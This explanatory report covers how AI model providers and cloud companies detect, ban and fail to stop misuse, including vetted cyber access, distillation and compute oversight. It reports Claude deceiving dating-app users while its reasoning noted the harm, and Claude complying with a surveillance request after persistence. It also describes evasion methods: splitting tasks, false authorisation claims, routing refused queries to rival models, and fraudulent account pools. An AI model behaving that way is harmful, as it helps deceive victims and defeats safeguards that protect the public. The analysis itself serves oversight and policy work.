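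Banks already have a legal shield of this kind under the USA PATRIOT Act, which lets registered institutions share information with one another about suspected money laundering and terrorism. FinCEN counts more than 7,200 registered institutions, but only about 65,000 of the 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in 2025 (1.4%) mentioned such sharing, so legal permission evidently hasn't made it routine. An exemption for AI companies would also need a way to correct errors, because one company's false accusation on a shared blocklist would get a user banned by all of them.

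### Auditors by 31 December

Outside inspection could show whether a firm's enforcement serves the public. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 January 2027, the companies are also to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they aim to have a committee of independent directors review compliance.

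These audits are unlikely to detect compliance capture. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the controls concern the models' behaviour, including whether they get into computer systems in unexpected ways. The published commitments do not require auditors to check whom a company bans or why. Each company will also choose and pay its own auditor, an arrangement that served Enron's investors badly. Even so, an auditor with access to account records could take a random sample of closed accounts and judge the decisions afresh, which no outsider can do.

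### Remedies and their costs

Takáts proposed a *safe harbour*, a period in which a bank with a good reporting record would face no fines for what it missed. FinCEN is moving in that direction with a rule proposed in April 2026, which would judge a bank's programme more by its results (FinCEN, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) expects supervisors to focus on serious or systemic failures instead of technical ones. For AI, a provider that met agreed monitoring standards could be free from liability for the misusers it missed. The drawback is that providers will do only what the standard lists, while misusers change their methods. A standard written with the help of the largest companies might also require systems that only they can afford.

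Takáts also suggested charging banks a fee for each report, which the government could return to the industry as a whole. The fee would discourage worthless reports without making the industry poorer. It would also deter some useful reports, and a government that charged companies for tips about bomb-makers would have trouble defending the policy after an attack.

A right to reasons and an appeal would help people whom a provider had banned by mistake. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to explain account suspensions, and larger online platforms must also handle complaints, though how far these duties apply to AI chatbots is unsettled. Explanations also help real abusers, because a hacker who learns which request triggered the ban will phrase it differently next time. By contrast, US law forbids banks to tell customers about a suspicious activity report. A workable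 compromise might be to tell the user the general category of violation and show the evidence only to an independent reviewer. The reviewers would cost money and would have to read users' private conversations.

Published error rates would let customers and governments compare providers, but they can easily make a provider look more accurate than it is. Suppose a provider closes a million automated spam accounts and 10,000 accounts that belong to real people, half of them wrongly. Its overall error rate is about 0.5%, but its error rate for real people is 50%. The figures would be useful only if every provider reported the two groups separately and let an independent party check the sample behind its figures.

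The most direct remedy is *liability for wrongful refusal*. In the earlier example, a provider that had to pay each wrongly banned customer the $900 they lost would stop closing accounts with less than a 9% chance of misuse, which is the best threshold for the public if there is no displacement. Real losses are much harder to estimate. Misusers would also sue, partly to see the provider's evidence, and a provider with little to fear from misuse would become more reluctant to ban anyone. Providers could also avoid the payments by rejecting risky-looking people at sign-up, so the liability would have to cover those refusals too, even though that is when the provider knows least about the person and the person has the least evidence of what they lost.

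## What model-API providers can detect and stop

A company that sells access to a hosted model knows very little about a customer at sign-up, but it can learn a lot afterwards because every request runs on its own computers. It can read what customers are trying to do, whereas a bank sees only their payments. It can act at sign-up, when a request arrives, while the model is answering, or weeks later, when investigators review an account's history.

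### Identity and payment checks

At sign-up, a provider typically sees the customer's email address, payment card and IP address, and it can also ask for a phone number or an identity document. These details help it exclude countries it doesn't serve and notice when a new account shares a card with a closed one. They don't show what the customer wants the model for, and criminals can use someone else's details. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that imitated the verification pages of other online services, had victims complete a real identity check through them, and took over the verified sessions. Sign-up checks also can't detect someone using a key stolen from an honest customer, as frkoo's group did.

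### Refusals

Developers train their models to decline harmful requests, which works fairly well against people who state their purpose. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian operator building tools to spy on other Iranians. The operator got further by splitting the work into ordinary web-development jobs and spreading them over small sessions. One product was a fake antivirus login page that sent victims' passwords to Telegram.

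Splitting a harmful task into smaller requests works because the model processes only the text it is given. Building a login page is a routine job, and so is sending the contents of a form to a messaging app. Someone has to see both requests together to recognise that they make a page for stealing passwords.

A user can also present a harmful task as authorised work, such as a security test ordered by the system's owner, and the model has only the user's word that the owner agreed. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which may come from a programmer who wants to fix them or from an attacker looking for a way in.

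In some frauds, the harmful fact never appears in the conversation. A Chinese studio built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human, although Claude was behind about three-quarters of the profiles. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of these fake profiles chatted with at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those for a legitimate companion app, and no single chat showed that the studio was deceiving its users. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled, including a few where its written reasoning had noted the harm.

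### Classifiers

A classifier is a separate program that reads requests and answers and estimates whether they belong to a forbidden category. The provider can then block the exchange or flag the account for review. This gives some protection when a user persuades the model to answer a request it first refused, as happened in a Chinese surveillance case where Claude complied after the user persisted.

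Classifiers work best when the subject itself is dangerous. In May 2026 Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project, to be carried out by a military research institute, aimed to alter how the chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity. The request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists. The platform's developer had set it up to send requests that Claude refused to a rival company's model.

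Another researcher was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher spent several weeks using Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are weaker and have lighter safeguards. Anthropic judged that their help was mostly clerical. In the displacement formula, the blocked work resumed but its effectiveness, e, was low, so the classifiers probably did some good.

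By contrast, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifier didn't block it, because the stated aim was to weaken a virus by removing a gene that disables the host's defences. Knowing which gene does this would also help someone who wanted to preserve the effect or transfer it to another virus.

Anthropic concluded from two further cases, involving venoms and toxins, that a classifier can't both allow beneficial uses and prevent harmful ones when the user's intent is hidden. OpenAI accepts a similar limit for hacking, saying that no system can guarantee it will prevent all misuse without severely affecting defensive work.

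### Reviewing many conversations together

Investigators can sometimes identify a user's intent by reading all of an account's conversations together. A user who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau asked Claude for help with price enquiries, supplier searches and tender documents, which could all be part of an honest purchasing job. But the account also contained briefings for the user's director on sending the goods through a third country to avoid European trade controls.

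A team in northern Yemen made the review harder by splitting work on rocket guidance software among several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and by hiding what the software was for. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all, and the team test-fired a guided rocket while it still had access. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the team asked Claude why.

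A provider can review activity across conversations only if it stores them. Some business customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the provider doesn't store their requests, and the chikungunya platform used such a service to hide its users' work. Reviews also take time. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate went from first access to bulk theft at one software company within hours, and a review that finds such an intruder the next day can protect only later victims.

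Providers sometimes get their first clue to misuse from outside the company. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group.

### Bans and reports to others

Closing an account stops further requests from it but doesn't undo finished work. A single Claude subscriber, probably a consultant in Mali, used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The platform runs on local machines with local models, so Anthropic's ban ended Claude's part in the engineering but left the platform in operation.

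A provider can also tell the police and other companies what it has found. In the dating-app case, Anthropic told Apple and Google how the studio had hidden features from their app reviewers. It also informed the AI developers whose models had supplied images and suggested replies. Such reports are especially useful against propaganda, because a model provider can see people preparing a campaign before they post anything on social media. Once the material is online, the model provider depends on others to learn whether anyone read it.

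### Rare misusers among a billion users

Suppose a provider has 1.2 billion weekly users, the number OpenAI announced in September 2026, and one in 100,000 of them is a misuser, or 12,000 people. Nobody knows the real rate. A detector that catches 90% of misusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 10,800 misusers and about 1.2 million other people. Fewer than one in 100 of the people flagged would be misusers.

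In the earlier example of account closures, the provider made the most money by closing any account with more than a 1% chance of misuse, while closures benefited the public only when that chance was above about 9%. An account this detector flags has a 0.9% chance of misuse, so the flag wouldn't justify a ban by either threshold.

A second stage of review improves the result dramatically. Suppose a slower and more careful program reads each flagged account's history, keeps 90% of the misusers on the list and clears 99% of the others. Human reviewers then examine the remainder, keeping 95% of the misusers and clearing 98% of the others:

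| Stage | Misusers flagged | Others flagged | Misusers as a share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 10,800 | 1,200,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second program | 9,720 | 12,000 | 45% |
| After human review | 9,234 | 240 | 97% |

The reviewers would have to examine 21,720 accounts a week. At half an hour each, this would take about 270 full-time staff, which a large company could afford. However, 23% of misusers now escape detection, up from 10%.

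The table's figures are optimistic because they assume that the second program's mistakes are unrelated to the first's. A security tester who looks like a hacker to the first program will probably look like one to the second. If the second program cleared only 90% of the innocent people, 120,000 would remain on the list, and misusers would make up about 7% of it instead of 45%.

Identity tiers also let the provider treat groups of users differently. Suppose it reserves advanced hacking help for 2 million verified people, 200 of whom are misusers. In this group, the same detector flags 180 misusers and about 2,000 others, few enough for staff to review every case. Among everyone else, the detector still makes about 1.2 million mistakes, but the provider can refuse the request instead of closing the account, and people with a professional need can apply for verification.

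Anthropic narrowed its search in a similar way when it examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in states it considers adversaries. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A few specialists could read all of these closely, but they could not do the same for every biology question on the service.

### What the published cases show

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of ratings for the threat the user poses, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact.

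Most people in the study used Claude to prepare attacks, and 560 (67%) used it to develop malicious software. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or getting from one computer to others inside a network they had broken into. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. More capable models may explain another part, because they can contribute more to the same request and so raise the score. The score also doesn't measure harm done, since someone who builds working malware can score highly without attacking anyone.

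In the study, the number of methods a person used was a poor guide to how dangerous they were. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the same work, reports that the least skilled people used about 16 methods on average and the most skilled about 20. A state-sponsored espionage group that Anthropic stopped in 2025 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 methods, while several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because its AI agents chose and carried out one step after another with little human direction. A classifier that looks at single requests would miss this, so Anthropic is developing signals to detect it.

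The 832 accounts are a subset of those Anthropic banned, so they can't show how much hacking it missed. They were chosen because investigators had enough detail to classify the activity, which means people who revealed little are probably under-represented.

The same applies to Anthropic's September 2026 report, the source of the frkoo case. It says that only one of its misuse cases, an unauthorised distillation, involved the Fable or Mythos models, which have the strongest safeguards. The safeguards are probably part of the reason. Staff at the Chinese developer Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills and turned to an older Claude model and a rival company's model, whose safeguards they thought weaker. But few people could misuse Mythos, because the public has no access to it. And if someone got past the safeguards without Anthropic noticing, there would be no case to report.

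OpenAI's evidence has the same limits. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that lured Indonesian men to a fake dating agency. Some of the workers gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice, which makes them easier to catch than criminals who hide their work. OpenAI estimated that the scam was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month, but its main evidence was what the scammers had typed, which it couldn't verify.

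The February report also gives rare evidence of what happened after a refusal. A person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The refusal seems to have done little to hinder the operators. OpenAI learned this only because the user came back, and most people who take a refused task elsewhere have no reason to return.

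Both companies choose which cases to publish, so a yearly rise in published cases could mean more misuse, better detection or a greater willingness to publish. The reports are good evidence that particular kinds of misuse happen and that providers can sometimes stop them, but they don't show what share of misuse providers detect.

### Vetted access to the strongest hacking models

Both companies now try to limit misuse for hacking partly by deciding in advance who may use a capability. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The project gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, which approaches the best human researchers at finding and exploiting software flaws, before any wider release. By June, Anthropic was extending the project to about 150 more organisations in over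 15 countries. A separate Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals use other Claude models for work that safeguards might otherwise block.

OpenAI started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described it as a shift from restricting what models do to checking who uses them, with plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. By late November, OpenAI was running it under the name Daybreak, with these levels:

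| Level | Who can have it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | General models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, with normal refusals |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved adults and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, for work such as analysing malware and checking fixes |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, with rare exceptions for individuals | Fewer refusals on the strongest general models, plus the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber, for authorised attacks on systems |
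| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations that pass a separate approval | OpenAI's strongest hacking model |

OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks, and how much the applicant could improve others' security. Buying a large contract doesn't guarantee approval. Approved organisations must enable the extra permissions for particular staff or projects, and may not resell them or build them into products for customers. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also verifies the organisation's security arrangements.

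How a model responds to a request can depend heavily on the user's level of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows this with a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write code that exploited the flaw. With trusted access, the same model wrote the code but refused to run it against a live target. Given the same request, GPT-5.5-Cyber built a program for attacking the live target and tested it on a local practice system. OpenAI said the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber was not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, only more permissive. Even approved users of GPT-5.5 were blocked from using it to steal passwords or attack other people's systems.

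Anthropic withholds Mythos from the public, while OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra to the public but blocks some uses of it. OpenAI rates Astra's hacking ability as Critical, which means that with the right tools the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Anyone with an account who can get past the refusals and classifiers can use that ability, whereas someone who wants to misuse Mythos has to gain access first. One criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. OpenAI's approach makes up for some of its extra risk by giving many more defenders a strong model.

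A government can also influence who gets access to a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI first released the model to a small group of partners at the US government's request and told the government which partners were taking part.

Most known results concern defenders' gains. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November. The model wrote working attacks for 948 of the 1,724 Linux flaws it reproduced, compared with 166 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla classed as high severity, and Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after receiving the reports. These fixes benefit Firefox users, but the same abilities would be dangerous if an extortionist had them.

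Judging whether the vetting works would require knowing how many approved users abused their access and what happened to the applicants OpenAI rejected. Vetted accounts are also unusually valuable to steal, so OpenAI requires phishing-resistant logins. Anthropic says criminals have already tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes.

Professional background is also an imperfect guide. One of the Chinese students whom Anthropic caught breaking into companies had interned at one security firm and was interviewing at another. That record would look good on an application for access, but a talented amateur with no employer normally can't apply for Daybreak Red.

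Vetting also loses its value once people who fail it can get similar abilities elsewhere. When OpenAI launched the programme in February, it predicted that many models with strong hacking skills, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available.

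## After a ban: disguised return and switching provider

After a provider closes an account, the user can return under another name (evasion) or switch to a competitor (displacement). Anthropic's classifier blocked a chikungunya request from the platform for life scientists, and Anthropic's later ban on the platform led to both.

In May 2026 Anthropic closed the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised its location, and notified governments and the relevant AI companies. The operator returned within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions opened under new identities. Its customers kept reaching Claude through services that stored none of their requests. The operator also refined the system that diverted sensitive biology questions to more permissive models, testing it to make sure none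 reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator described it as a fix for excessive refusals.

The ban cut off the operator's access for a few days. The classifier probably achieved more, because it kept the most dangerous questions away from Claude. Nobody outside the platform knows how useful the other models' answers were, but the chikungunya research continued.

### The market in resold and stolen access

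Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China, Russia or Iran. In China, resellers called "transfer stations" sell access to them anyway. They open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, and also use keys stolen from real customers. The account used to draft the orthopoxvirus grant application belonged to one such reseller. More than a dozen unrelated customers used it to exchange tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

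Resale makes bans less precise. Closing a reseller's account cuts off all its customers, including any who did nothing harmful, and each of them can buy access from another reseller. Resale also makes reviewing an account's whole history less useful, because the history mixes several people's conversations.

When a thief uses a stolen key, the provider bills the key's owner and records the misuse under the owner's name, so an innocent company may face a large bill, an accusation of hacking or a suspended service. Even a careful company can lose its keys, since the ShinyHunters suspects took some keys from the victim's software suppliers. Anthropic says that such fraud harms legitimate customers but gives no figure for their losses.

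Some resellers save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI developers. The Chinese company SenseTime trained models on transcripts it had bought from resellers. Another Chinese developer, MiniMax, ran a reselling service through a shell company that concealed the connection. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and none of MiniMax's own, which suggests to Anthropic that MiniMax set it up to collect the conversations.

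### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model, discards the poor answers, and trains a "student" model on the rest. Training adjusts the student's weights so that it gives a higher probability to each successive word the teacher wrote. With enough examples, the student also learns to answer similar questions it was not trained on. Developers particularly want the teacher's reasoning, the working it produces before an answer, because it shows the student how to reach the answer as well as the answer itself.

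AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that in one small case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used them to improve one of Alibaba's models.

Distillation is legal and common. Anthropic's head of threat research told Bloomberg that the company uses it to improve its own models, according to *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026). Anthropic objects to covert copying through fake accounts, which its terms forbid. It also reports that, in its own experiments, student models gained dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the copied answers contained little about either subject, and that the teacher's safeguards did not carry over. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this finding, but if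 it is right, distillation could weaken enforcement over time by helping to build the models that banned users can turn to.

### Alibaba's second pool of accounts

Anthropic attributes distillation campaigns since February 2026 to seven Chinese companies. It gives totals for five of them over periods of different lengths, so daily averages are easier to compare:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
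|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

Alibaba reached Claude mainly through two pools of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so competing developers were using the same resellers.

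Neither bans nor publicity ended the campaigns. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*. All three appear again in the September report. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had made nearly 29 million exchanges since April, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). The later total for May to July is more than five times as large. Better detection may account for part of the difference, but the campaign continued after Anthropic exposed it.

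Spreading traffic over many accounts makes each one look ordinary. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, fewer than six a day per account. At Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, each account averaged about 850, a lot for a person but plausible for a programmer running AI agents. Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts before acting, instead of banning them one at a time.

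Many of Moonshot's requests came from its own customers, who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. Moonshot forwarded their questions to Claude, showed them Claude's answers and saved some of the exchanges for training. This kind of evasion exposed the secrets of people who had never dealt with Anthropic. One customer, an engineer working for a large Chinese state-owned company, had included internal code and working passwords. DeepSeek did much the same, and in one case passed on working credentials for a Russian government database.

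### The dispute over distillation

The companies have said little in public. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters in February (Babu, *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*). Alibaba had not responded to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the paper reported the June accusation (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). After the September report, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not reply to a request sent outside office hours.

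In April, a White House memo had made a similar accusation, describing "industrial-scale campaigns" by mostly China-based actors. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's plan would frighten Chinese laboratories, and the traffic Anthropic counted over the next three months supports that doubt.

On 8 September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad). The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

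China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the next day as groundless. It called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). Chinese officials had been slightly more conciliatory in private talks in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, though AsiaOne reports that they made no concrete commitments. The Chinese defence is stronger against the complaint about copying than the complaint about fraud, because a lawful training method doesn't excuse stolen keys or false identities.

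The evidence is also in dispute. Chen and Li object that the agencies offered no proof, and *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports the same objection from researchers to an earlier US claim about Moonshot. The advisory lists the models and skills that each company allegedly copied, but it dates DeepSeek's copying of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, before Anthropic released that model in September 2025. Anthropic's account is more detailed and gives counts, but outsiders can't check them against its records.

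Even if all the accusations are true, distillation may explain only part of China's progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. If the latter two are right, blocking distillation completely would slow Chinese developers without stopping them.

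### Moving to a less guarded rival

Zhipu's move from Fable, Anthropic's strongest model on general sale, to less guarded models is the clearest published case of a switch between hosted providers. Fable's safeguards frustrated Zhipu's attempt to copy its hacking skills. Before releasing its own GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu then used another American company's leading model to solve hacking exercises, and the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Anthropic doesn't name the other company or say how much GLM 5.3 gained, so the case shows that safeguards can push users to other models but not how much of the harm they prevented.

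A misuser who can switch freely will choose whichever model gives the most help after its safeguards have done their work. In this example, the figures are invented:

| Provider | Model's ability | Share of harmful help that gets past safeguards | Help the misuser receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| B | 90 | 30% | 27 |
| C | 80 | 90% | 72 |

The misuser goes to C and receives 72. If A tightened its safeguards until nothing got through, the misuser would still receive 72. If C cut its share to 25%, C would offer only 20, and the misuser could get at most 27, from B. A provider's safeguards therefore protect the public only as far as those of its weakest comparable rival. The rival must be comparable in ability, because an unguarded model with an ability of 5 would be no use to this misuser.

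The example exaggerates how freely people switch. Some won't look for another provider, and others won't know which one is most permissive. But a service such as the biology platform can choose a provider for all its customers at once. The example also shows why a company has little commercial reason to be strict on its own. Strict safeguards annoy its lawful customers, while much of the misuse they block may just move to a rival.

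Some misusers work with several models from the start, so they have a replacement ready before any ban. OpenAI observes that they may use different models at different stages of an operation. Its own model handled some of the paperwork for the Chinese influence campaign when a ChatGPT user asked it to edit status reports. The campaign also used at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on local machines, most notably Chinese models. The fake dating apps likewise divided their work among several companies' models, so each provider saw a part that could easily have looked minor.

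### Sharing information

Providers can combine these pieces by sharing what they find. 3DTested reports that after the February campaigns, Anthropic was sharing technical signs of distillation with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities. The three US agencies also want model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one service, to compare suspicious activity. This should work best against resellers, because several developers may depend on the same network.

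The biology platform shows the limits of sharing information. Anthropic told the other affected companies about it in May, yet the operator regained access to Claude within days and found other models that would answer. A list of closed accounts soon goes out of date when new identities are easy to get. Information about the organisation behind the accounts stays useful for longer, but it is harder to establish and does more damage if it is wrong. Most people a detector flags are innocent, so a warning from another company should prompt a review instead of an automatic ban. Under competition law, agreeing to refuse the same customers is also riskier than exchanging technical warnings.

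The agencies also advise companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that the copied answers are less useful as training data. This avoids alerting the distiller, who might otherwise switch accounts. But an innocent customer under suspicion would also get worse answers without knowing it, and so would have no reason to appeal or check the answers elsewhere. A programmer, for example, might build the errors into a product. A refusal would harm that customer less, because the customer would notice it.

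### Common minimum standards

A rule that every provider must block certain help would directly address the weakest rival. In the example above, cutting C's share to 25% reduces the misuser's help from 72 to 27, while improvements at A have no effect. But if anyone can download a model with an ability of 50 and no safeguards, the misuser gets at least 50 however strict the three providers are, so the rule reduces the help only from 72 to 50.

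A standard that covered only American companies would also leave out popular competitors. Chen and Li cite figures from the aggregator OpenRouter, according to which Chinese models had higher weekly usage than American ones for 19 consecutive weeks up to early September 2026. Global Times has an interest in promoting Chinese models, and usage on one service doesn't measure ability. Still, the figures suggest that many developers already know how to reach a provider outside American jurisdiction. An American standard would help most where the leading American models are far ahead, as they may be in hacking.

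### Identity checks and restricted countries

Anthropic's systems can require people to verify their identity when an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and Anthropic bans those who fail. These checks make evasion more expensive. If a borrowed identity cost $50, replacing a pool of 5,000 accounts would cost $250,000, which a company like Alibaba could easily afford. If Anthropic found and closed the whole pool every week, the cost would rise to $13 million a year, so identity checks work much better when detection is fast.

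An honest person in a restricted country can't pass the identity check, because their genuine documents show where they live. Most of the research Anthropic found in a 30-day search of activity from adversary states was civilian science. In May 2026, Anthropic banned a researcher who said the aim was to develop painkillers and antidepressants from animal venoms. The same work could also have produced paralysing agents, but Anthropic said it banned the researcher for evading its regional restrictions.

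Researchers in that position can use a domestic model or buy access from a reseller, who may record their work and sell it. Regional restrictions therefore send lawful customers to resellers, who gain income, traffic that helps hide their other customers, and more conversations to sell to distillers. Lifting the restrictions would remove much of this demand, but it would also give military laboratories and surveillance contractors easier access.

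Vetting individual researchers would be a compromise. Anthropic concludes from its biology cases that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the strongest biology abilities. But to include researchers in restricted countries, it would have to judge whether a civilian virologist at a state laboratory could keep the answers from military colleagues, which even the virologist might not know.

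## What cloud providers can detect and stop

The largest open-weight models need more chips than most people own, so a misuser who switches to them from hosted models may still depend on a compute provider.

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, made an early case for enforcement through compute providers. They proposed that the US government require these companies to verify customers who rent very large amounts of computing power, keep records of their use and report high-risk customers. They argued that renting out chips allows more control than selling them, because a rented chip stays in the provider's building, where the provider knows how much each customer uses and can end the service at any moment. Nobody can recall an exported chip, and its owner can combine it with others for any purpose. When they wrote,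 Chinese companies could rent advanced American chips that US law barred them from buying, and American cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting.

### Securer, record keeper, verifier, enforcer

Heim and colleagues developed the idea into four roles. As a *securer*, the provider protects its customers' models from theft with guards, locks and network defences. They thought good ordinary measures would stop most opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not state-backed hackers. As a *record keeper*, the provider keeps data on who rented what, so investigators can trace incidents. As a *verifier*, it checks customers' identities and whether their jobs match what they declared. As an *enforcer*, it slows, refuses or ends service.

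Suppose a law requires developers to notify the government before training a model above a certain size. A customer books 20,000 chips and tells the provider that it will train several small models. The provider verifies the customer's identity, compares the chips' activity with that description, and asks for an explanation if the two don't match. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the provider can suspend the job or tell the regulator.

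A cloud provider can easily close an account because it controls the machines, but blocking a particular model is much harder because the provider doesn't normally know which model a customer is running.

### What a provider sees without reading customers' data

Providers collect a lot of information just to send bills and keep their machines working. Heim and colleagues examined what each kind could reveal and how a customer might hide it:

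| What the provider can observe | What it helps to establish | How a customer could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment card, IP address | Who the customer is | Use a false or borrowed identity |
| Number and type of chips, hours rented | The most computing the customer can have done | Very hard with one provider, but the customer can split the work among several |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Whether many chips are working on one job | Change how the job runs, probably making it slower |
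| How busy each chip and its memory are | Whether the job is training or running a model | Change how the job runs, probably making it slower |
| Code and data | What the job is for | Providers normally can't inspect these |

Training a leading model leaves a recognisable pattern. Tens of thousands of chips work at a nearly constant rate, exchange data with each other in regular ways and communicate little with the internet. By contrast, a model serving the public usually has continuous internet traffic, and its workload rises and falls with its users' daily routines.

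Researchers have trained classifiers to recognise what kind of computing a job is doing. One group used records of more than 3,000 jobs from a computing cluster at MIT to distinguish ten designs of AI model with 95% accuracy. Other classifiers, some using only power data, did about as well on different kinds of heavy computing. Heim and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to a commercial cloud, because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Customers who wanted to deceive the provider would be harder to classify. Even at 95% accuracy, a provider with 2,000 large jobs would misjudge about 100 of them, which is too many to report to a regulator without further checks. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that customers declare what they are doing and that providers follow up doubtful cases.

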